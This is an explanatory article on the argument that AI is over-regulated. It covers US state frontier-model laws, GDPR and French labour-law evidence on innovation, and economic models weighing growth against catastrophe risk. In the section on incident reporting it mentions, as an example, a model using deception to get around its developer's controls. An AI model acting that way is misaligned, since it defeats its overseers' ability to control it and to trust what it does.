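# The "excessive regulation" argument against AI safety rules, and what governments and summits did with it

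## The argument that AI is over-regulated, and the rules it targets

The excessive regulation argument is the claim that the innovation, competition or national advantage lost to rules on artificial intelligence outweighs the harm those rules prevent. Politicians, AI companies, investors and trade groups make it. US Vice President JD Vance made it in a speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European caution.

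The label "excessive regulation" covers at least five claims. They need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest, but in practice speakers combine them. For example, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, covers big companies' legal budgets, contradictory state laws and the advantage of Chinese rivals within a few sentences.

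### Five versions of the argument

The simplest version of the argument concerns compliance cost, which is what a firm spends in money, staff and delay to meet a rule. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two lawyers who place themselves on opposite sides of the regulation debate, count paperwork, the expense of re-engineering a product, and opportunity cost, or what the same people and money would have earned in their best alternative use. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory work. This spending leads to fewer experiments and later launches only if the money would otherwise have gone into research and the amount is large enough to make a noticeable difference.

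In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, takes this spread as a sign of how unpredictable the cost is, though guesses by chatbots are thin evidence. Even the highest estimate is less than the work of two full-time employees, and the draft applied to models that cost $100 million or more to train. The estimates don't account for delay, however, and holding back a launch for months could hurt a developer far more than the paperwork.

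Another version of the argument is that uniform rules burden small firms more than large ones. A lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a client with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so the same duty takes up a larger share of the small firm's budget. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the name "Little Tech" for the start-ups and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and its *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that they can neither keep their products out of a single state nor pass the costs on to customers. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia cited the burden on small firms when he vetoed a 2025 bill on high-risk systems, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring or credit, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* by the start-up lobby group Engine. Evidence from European privacy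 law also supports the argument, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the heavier burden on small firms as the best-supported finding in that literature. The argument holds only if the cost is fixed regardless of firm size and the law covers small firms. As a remedy, the 2026 paper endorses a tiered law with the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

The patchwork version of the argument objects to the number of differing state or national rules that one company must meet at the same time. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states that year. Most bills fail, though. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the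 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption.

Costs multiply only when rules differ in ways that one compliance program cannot cover. Some rules do differ this way. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, points to laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a company could use to make them (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The state laws on frontier models are a poor example of the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists different deadlines for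 reporting a serious incident, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but a developer that reports everywhere within 72 hours meets all three.

Then there is the race with rival countries, usually the United States against China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets out three premises that must all be true for a country to gain by dropping its rules:

- A burst of speed has to become a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
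- Safety rules have to slow development enough to matter.
- Arriving first has to bring more security than a lightly governed rush takes away.

Abiri, a law professor who opposes the argument, rejects all three. He disputes the durable lead by citing Stanford's AI Index, in which the top American model's margin over the best Chinese one on a public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He concedes that a short lead could still justify the bargain if it brought decisive strategic benefits, so the dispute is over what a country could do with a lead of a year or a few months. He also points out that China has binding rules of its own, and that Baidu waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot. The Baidu case supports his point that Chinese developers are regulated, but it also shows a safety rule delaying a launch by half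 a year.

The remaining version of the argument is that a legislature acting early has to guess what the technology will look like and may lock in today's companies and methods. Rinehart objected that the RAISE draft focused on making the model itself safe, while companies were moving safety work to filters, human oversight and monitoring around the model. The objection is persuasive where a statute prescribes a technique and legislators are slow to amend it. But the case for waiting depends on delay doing little harm, which would not hold if a large, irreversible harm came first. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest passing a rule now but having it take effect only when AI tools can do the compliance work below a set cost. They expect some compliance costs to remain even with automation.

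### The case for rules

Supporters of regulation point out that the people an AI system harms are often neither its developer nor its customers. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Courts could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that they are unlikely to do so reliably under present law, at least for harms that arise from many AI agents interacting, because a victim would struggle to prove who caused what.

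The same paper describes how competition makes this worse. Companies benefit from speed immediately, whereas safety research is expensive at the start and much of its benefit goes to other companies, so each company has reason to underinvest in it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, wrote that the act would ensure "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". He also wrote that most AI companies would have to change little. That suggests compliance would cost them little, but it also raises some doubt about the benefit, because a law that requires existing practice prevents harm only if some company would otherwise have let its practice slip.

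Rules may also help the companies they bind. Abiri argues that clear duties reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though his investor survey covers digital assets, so the argument applies to AI only by analogy. Politicians who worry about over-regulation also make this point. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". Companies that complain about a patchwork of rules also want predictability, and the single national standard they ask for would itself be a rule.

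### What the rules demand

A binding rule is a duty in law or treaty whose breach has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment is a published promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A statute can make a voluntary commitment binding. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, a large developer would write and publish its own safety plan and then have to comply with it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts.

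Safety rules vary greatly in how much they require. The lightest requirement is to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state bills, international codes and company proposals, found such a plan in every one, along with duties to assess and reduce risks.

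Incident reporting adds work only when something goes wrong, such as when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls. All three state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A third-party audit, a check of a developer's safety practices by an independent body, costs more and gives outsiders access to the company. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. California and New York dropped audit requirements from their bills before the governors signed them. The Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The FRONTIER Act would require a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether the very largest developers' plans are good enough. Schruers objects that lawmakers have yet to define what an AI audit would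 measure.

The main worry about pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, is that the launch may have to wait for the result. Such testing remains voluntary in the United States. According to CSIS, five developers have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

Liability rules instead make the developer pay damages if its model causes harm. The company files no forms and waits for no approval, but it cannot easily budget for a loss of unknown size. Whether liability is a heavier burden than testing depends on how readily courts find developers responsible.

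Licensing is the most demanding rule because developers need permission to proceed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, and argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what such systems cost to build. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. The FRONTIER Act would instead let a registered developer proceed unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless renewed.

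### Who the rules cover

Most of these laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also use 10^26. They add financial tests as well, and the states reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

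Because lawmakers can measure computation, they use it as a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for a practical compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can observe. Computation thresholds can also become outdated. KPMG says only a few companies may meet the state thresholds today, but the number could rise quickly by 2030. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it.

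Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, determines whether a company must follow one set of rules or several. Floor preemption overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force, so it would remove only some of the differences between states' rules.

### A worked example of fixed costs

The figures here are invented. Suppose a law makes every AI developer publish a safety plan, report incidents and hire an auditor, and complying costs $1 million a year whatever the developer's size. Now suppose the legislature adds a threshold of 10^26 operations, which a start-up's models do not reach.

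| | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Compliance cost without a threshold | $1 million (20% of budget) | $1 million (0.02%) |
| Compliance cost with the threshold | $0 | $1 million (0.02%) |

Without the threshold, the start-up would spend a fifth of its budget on compliance, a share one thousand times as large as the frontier developer's. If five states each imposed a separate $1 million version, the start-up would have nothing left, while the frontier developer would spend only 0.1 percent of its budget. The threshold removes the start-up's burden entirely. The start-up also could not cross the threshold by accident. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California law, puts the cost of a training run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than ten times the start-up's whole budget.

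An exemption can fail to cover some start-ups. The RAISE draft that Rinehart criticized also applied to models built on top of covered ones, and many start-ups build on other companies' models. A larger problem is that much of what small firms complain about has nothing to do with frontier safety. At a founders' roundtable that Axios (2026) ran with sponsorship from a start-up lobby group, the chief executive of a company called Phaselaw said that complying with every applicable law was nearly impossible, but he was talking about privacy laws. The bill that Youngkin vetoed concerned high-risk uses of AI. Such duties depend on what a firm does with data or AI, so a compute threshold gives a start-up no relief from them.

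## Before AI laws: what earlier regulation did to innovation

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation, so people on both sides of the debate use evidence from older rules. They most often cite European privacy law, which covers digital firms, including very small ones. Researchers have also studied labor law, environmental standards, and rules for financial technology and medical devices. The main difficulty in every case is working out what would have happened without the rule.

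### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires firms to get informed consent to process much of the personal data they use, and it lets people ask to see or delete the data a firm holds about them. Fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 left in the quarter when it did. About a third of the apps on offer disappeared, and new app launches fell by 47.2 percent.

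The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so the case that consumers lost much depends on the apps that developers never launched. Janßen and colleagues argue that this loss depends on how well developers can predict success. If they could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a costly rule would stop only the failures, but if they have no idea, a rule that halves the number of launches also halves the number of hits. To test this, the economists compared the fall in launches with the fall in usage of each quarter's new apps. Usage fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as launches did, which fits complete unpredictability. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell a little less, by 40 percent, so developers may have been able to predict success to some extent. Using a model of demand in which apps partly replace one another, the economists estimated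 that the fall in launches would lower consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32 percent in the long run.

Janßen and colleagues lacked a control group because the GDPR applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data, wherever the firm is based, and they could find no part of the world that the law had not affected. Among apps by EU developers, 42.1 percent left within a year. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the law's global reach, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the law would produce the same pattern.

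Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google's own purge of its app store could explain the drop in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and in 2018 it carried out the first big purge in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store saw no comparable collapse, losing about a tenth of its apps in the period before the law and about a tenth after. Several facts that Janßen and colleagues present as evidence of the GDPR's effect are equally consistent with a purge. The apps that disappeared had few users and few recent updates. Apps that asked for sensitive data were more likely to disappear, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

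Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in launches, because new apps also fell by half at Apple by late 2018. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR probably kept some apps off the market, but how many is much less certain. The 32 percent estimate assumes that the law caused the entire fall in launches.

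Studies of venture capital can use a better comparison. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, collected 21,726 funding deals from July 2017 to September 2018. They subtracted the change in the United States after GDPR took effect from the change in the EU, so that anything affecting both markets equally cancels out (difference-in-differences). Relative to the American trend, the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.

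That version had only about four months of data after the law took effect. The final version covers January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS (2021), which publishes the journal it appeared in, reported a 26.1 percent drop in monthly deals. The drop was about 31 percent for ventures that depend heavily on data, and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. There is no obvious reason a general European slump would hit data-heavy firms hardest, so the GDPR is a more believable cause of this drop than of the apps' disappearance.

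Comparing the EU with the United States may overstate the effect, because a deal that moves from one to the other is counted twice. If an investor backs a start-up in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU loses a deal, the United States gains one, and the gap between them grows by two. Jia and colleagues got similar results when they used the rest of the world as the comparison, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out, because investors could have gone there too. Some of the effect does seem to come from Americans staying away. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that rely more and less on data. In the European industries that rely more on data, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. That hurts European founders,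 since venture investment averages only 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU against 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, though investors who avoid Europe can still spend the money elsewhere.

The evidence also covers less than a year after the law took effect, and the drop was largest in the first six months. The study's sponsor, DCI, wrote in a press release that the long-run effect was unclear. People tend to leave out this caution in policy debates. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a think-tank commentary, presents 26 percent as the fall in venture investment since the law. It also cites a transatlantic funding gap of $1.21 trillion from 2015 to 2024, a period that includes more than three years before the GDPR took effect. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness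 also listed the burden of digital rules among the reasons for Europe's lag.

### The cost of a threshold

Governments can exempt small firms from burdensome rules, but a firm just below the threshold then has a reason to stay there. In France, for example, firms cluster just below 50 employees. A company that reaches 50 must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties.

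Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether those firms also innovate less. In their model, successful research makes a firm grow, and growth past 50 employees brings the new burden, so a firm just below that size gains least from research. Above 50 employees, the burden works like a tax on profit and makes further growth slightly less valuable.

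The economists matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises with size in nearly a straight line, dips just before 50 employees and then rises more slowly. Since firms of 48 employees might differ from others for many reasons, they ran a stronger test on 20,640 manufacturers that exported. When foreign demand for a firm's products grew for reasons outside its control, the firm usually patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others.

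To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they compared how steeply patenting rises with firm size above and below 50 employees. The slope above 50 is 94.9 percent of the slope below. In their model this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where τ is the hidden tax and η describes how quickly extra research spending runs into diminishing returns. Earlier studies estimated η at about 1.5, so (1 − τ)² = 0.949 and the tax is about 2.6 percent of profit. The model then implies 5.7 percent less innovation across the economy, which would lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

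The firm-level finding is much more secure than the estimated 5.7 percent loss. The two slopes are 1.80 and 1.71, and the gap between them is smaller than the standard error on the steeper one, 0.105. When the economists simulated this uncertainty, the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of about 1 percent to about 10 percent. Raising η from 1.3 to 2 lowers the estimated loss from 9.2 to 2.9 percent. For exporting manufacturers alone, a separate calculation based on the demand shocks gave a loss of 14.4 percent. The direction seems right, but the size of the loss is too uncertain to quote to a decimal place in an argument about AI.

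Aghion and colleagues sorted patents by how often later patents cited them and by how novel their text was, and found that the French rule reduced only the incremental ones. A firm with 49 employees has little reason to pursue a small improvement that would take it to 51, but it may still pursue a breakthrough that would take it to 200.

### When rules lead to innovation

Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that regulation can also encourage innovation. They claimed that well-designed environmental standards can trigger "innovation offsets," improvements that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that has to cut its waste may discover that it was throwing away material it had paid for. This idea became known as the Porter hypothesis.

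Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected that same year that a company shouldn't need a law to make it save money. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarized their figures. Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, and the estimated offsets came to less than $2 billion, or under two cents for each dollar spent. Cleaner air and water may still have made pollution control worth the money, even if it didn't pay for itself.

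Researchers have since split the hypothesis into versions usually labelled weak, strong and narrow (Lah and Kotnik, 2025, *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*). The weak version holds that rules lead to some innovation, and the strong version adds that this innovation makes firms or countries more productive. The narrow version holds that flexible rules, which set a goal and leave the method open, are better at encouraging innovation than rules that prescribe a technique.

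The weak version has decent support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. This result is modest, because we would expect companies to invent ways to pollute less when a government makes pollution expensive, and some of the engineers doing that work may have been moved from other projects.

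The strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive, would undermine the excessive regulation argument, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Noisy data can hide a real effect, but a literature this size would probably have revealed a large and general loss of competitiveness. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of single firms or industries. The OECD describes a mechanism that could explain this difference, in which firms that cannot cope with a rule close, new ones enter, and production moves to the more productive. A country can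 then gain overall even if many of the companies lobbying its legislature lose.

Abiri applies this history to AI and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD." Emission rules helped create demand for a particular product, the electric car. A rule that makes an AI developer publish a safety plan has no such effect on its own, though it could create a market for testing tools, security and audits. Pressure to make models reliable might also improve them for ordinary customers. Both effects are plausible, but the environmental studies don't measure them.

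### Sandboxes and medical devices

Governments can change how they supervise a new product, as well as which duties they impose on it. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests its product on real customers for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016.

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche found that firms that entered the sandbox raised 15 percent more capital afterward than comparable firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. The main worry is selection, because the regulator admits the applicants it finds promising, and investors would probably have liked many of them anyway. The sandbox admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could also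 compare early entrants with later ones. This reduces the problem, but the timing of entry may not be random either. They attribute the gain partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors learning more about the firms. The second reason does not fit well with the idea that regulators only get in the way, since contact with the regulator made young companies easier to trust. The study does not establish whether customers were better off.

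Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* looks at safety as well as innovation, and it may be the best evidence in this literature for deregulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes, with the strictest approval process for the highest. It sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers, an economist, compared the types it moved with similar types it did not. After the change, companies invented more and better devices of the reclassified types. More firms entered the market, small and inexperienced firms gained the most, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper.

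Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably rise, and for some types the rate of harmful events fell. Rogers attributes this to liability. The strictest federal approval protects a manufacturer from many lawsuits under state law, so a company that loses this protection faces more legal risk if its product is dangerous. On this account, deregulation was safe partly because courts took over some of the regulator's work. The FDA also chose which devices to deregulate, presumably ones that years of use had shown to be fairly safe, so the results provide little evidence of what would happen if it relaxed approval for a new and poorly understood device.

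### What managers say they would do

All of this concerns other industries, but Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar tested reactions to AI rules directly in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). They recruited more than a thousand American managers, showed a randomly chosen group a possible form of AI regulation, such as a general AI law or rules from their own industry's regulator, and then asked all the managers about their plans. Because the selection was random, any systematic difference in the answers came from reading about regulation.

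Managers who had read about regulation planned to use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes and gave more weight to safety and transparency. They also planned to spend a larger share of their budgets on developing an AI strategy, and less on training employees to use AI and buying AI products from outside.

The experiment measured managers' intentions minutes after they read about regulation, and no one had to spend anything. The text may also have made AI seem riskier to them, so some of the 16 percent may be a reaction to that risk. The managers were also customers for AI rather than developers of frontier models. Still, randomized evidence on AI and company behavior is rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to develop and use AI responsibly. Only two were controlled experiments,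 and most relied on interviews.

### Why fewer apps, deals or patents can be a poor guide

Economists use "welfare" to mean the net benefit to everyone. A safety rule's effect on welfare includes at least what customers gain or lose, what companies gain or lose, and the harm the rule prevents, including harm to people who never bought the product. Counts of apps, deals and patents are easier to obtain, but any of them can fall while welfare rises, or the reverse.

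Apps are the simplest example of why counting lost products can mislead, since a third of a store's apps can disappear while accounting for only 3.3 percent of its use. Janßen and colleagues therefore estimated the value of the missing apps as well as their number. But their welfare figure leaves out any benefit of privacy that users don't notice when they choose an app, and privacy was the law's purpose. They did find some improvement in privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterward, though part of that decline had started earlier.

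A venture deal is an input, a sign that investors hoped for a profit, which may come from a useful product or from taking customers away from a rival. Research spending is ambiguous in the same way. Aghion and colleagues point out that less innovation could in theory raise welfare, because companies may spend too much on research that mainly captures someone else's market. They concluded that in France the loss of useful knowledge outweighed the savings, and estimated the net cost as equal to at least 2.2 percent of consumption. That estimate treats the labor rules purely as a tax and gives no value to whatever workers gained from a works council or a safety committee.

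Counts of start-ups or patents can also miss harm caused by regulation. Jia and colleagues cite research by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker on American states whose medical privacy laws slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Miller and Tucker estimate that a 10 percent increase in adoption can prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying a useful model could also harm people, and they would be as hard to identify as the people a safety rule saves.

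### What carries over to frontier AI

Laws on high-risk AI systems also burden young and small firms more heavily than others, and this became part of the dispute over what the EU AI Act would cost. It matters much less for the American laws on frontier models, because their thresholds exempt nearly all such firms.

Those thresholds could still encourage developers to stay just below them, as French firms did. A developer might train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, or try to keep its revenue just under $500 million. The incentive is probably weaker than in France, where some of the burden grows with payroll. A safety plan costs roughly the same for a large model as for a slightly larger one, so growing further past the threshold adds little cost. And if a more capable model is worth billions, few companies would give it up to avoid paperwork.

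Neither the French study nor the GDPR studies measured delay, which is likely to hurt a frontier developer more than the paperwork. Medical devices are the closest precedent, because the FDA decides on a product before it reaches patients. But the FDA had years of injury reports before it relaxed its rules. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a regulator may have to decide how strictly to treat the newest model with little experience of it.

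Frontier rules will also be difficult to study with the methods that worked elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues had data on 182,347 firms, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one firm's decision to enter, leave or postpone a launch could change the average. These companies also sell worldwide, so a law in California or Brussels may change their behavior everywhere and leave nothing to compare it with. The study of apps was spoiled by the same problem.

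It is also harder to measure whether frontier AI laws prevent harm to outsiders. Rogers could check whether deregulation had hurt people because defective devices injure patients often enough to produce a rate. The disasters that frontier laws aim to prevent would be rare and very large. If, for illustration, some kind of AI catastrophe had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore not prove that safety rules were unnecessary in a country that repealed them, or that they worked in a country that kept them.

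## Models of the trade-off between speed and safety

No one can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so economists assume a level of risk and use models to work out how much caution it justifies. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the models are still useful because they show which guesses determine the answer, and therefore what someone has to believe to justify delay.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

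Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person by a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Another year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v(c), where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore stop when

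v(c) = g/δ.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v starts at about 6. He set g at 10 percent, five times the country's long-run growth rate. If the yearly risk, δ, is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

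How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so adding 4 to it takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e^4 ≈ 55). When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift, and v reaches 10 much sooner. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones got these results:

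| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says he made up both risk figures. The useful finding is how much the answer depends on the assumptions. With γ at 1, doubling the yearly risk cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero. Two people who agree on everything an AI would do could still disagree about whether to run it if one of them cares more about becoming very rich.

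In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. With γ at 2, it should accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent, because the benefit of extra years of life isn't capped in the way the benefit of extra wealth is. In this model, the best case for speed therefore comes from medicine rather than income. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

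Jones's inequality can be used to weigh a rule's effect on growth against its effect on extinction risk, although Jones doesn't model regulation himself. With v at 6, one percentage point of growth is worth a sixth of a percentage point of yearly extinction risk. A rule that cut growth from 10 to 9 percent would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to less than about 0.83 percent. If it didn't lower the risk, it would slow growth for no benefit. People who accept the model can therefore still disagree about whether a particular rule would lower the risk enough to be worthwhile.

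### Why learning favors a slow start

Jones left out the option of waiting until people know more about the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds its model around that option. In the model, an economy with many sectors can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that these harmed students.

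In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the new technology will cause one. Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that it will, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years would lower the 20 percent to about 8. Sectors that wait can still act on this information, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up adoption later. The example assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50 percent chance that a sector could not switch back to the old technology. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

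If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage as the technology's abilities grow, and because a short delay loses little compared with very large future gains. This goes against the common claim that the promise of AI makes delay especially harmful. But the case for slower adoption holds only if a disaster would do more damage in a sector than the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although still gradually.

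The result also assumes that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If harms show up only through use, society learns little by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI. The model works only when growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent, so it doesn't apply to Jones's 10 percent growth rate.

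In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation. A uniform tax on AI use would slow everyone down without changing who adopts it first. A temporary ban on only the most harmful uses can change the order, and Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the European Union's separate treatment of high-risk systems. The model supports laws on frontier models less directly, because those laws regulate how companies develop a technology more than where they use it.

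### When competition erodes safety, and when it doesn't

A single government chooses the pace in both of those models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

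Three numbers determine how much safety the teams choose:

- n is the number of teams.
- e, for enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival and 1 if it finds that as bad as a disaster.
- μ is the range of possible capability, and a larger μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. Halving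 the enmity lowers it to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

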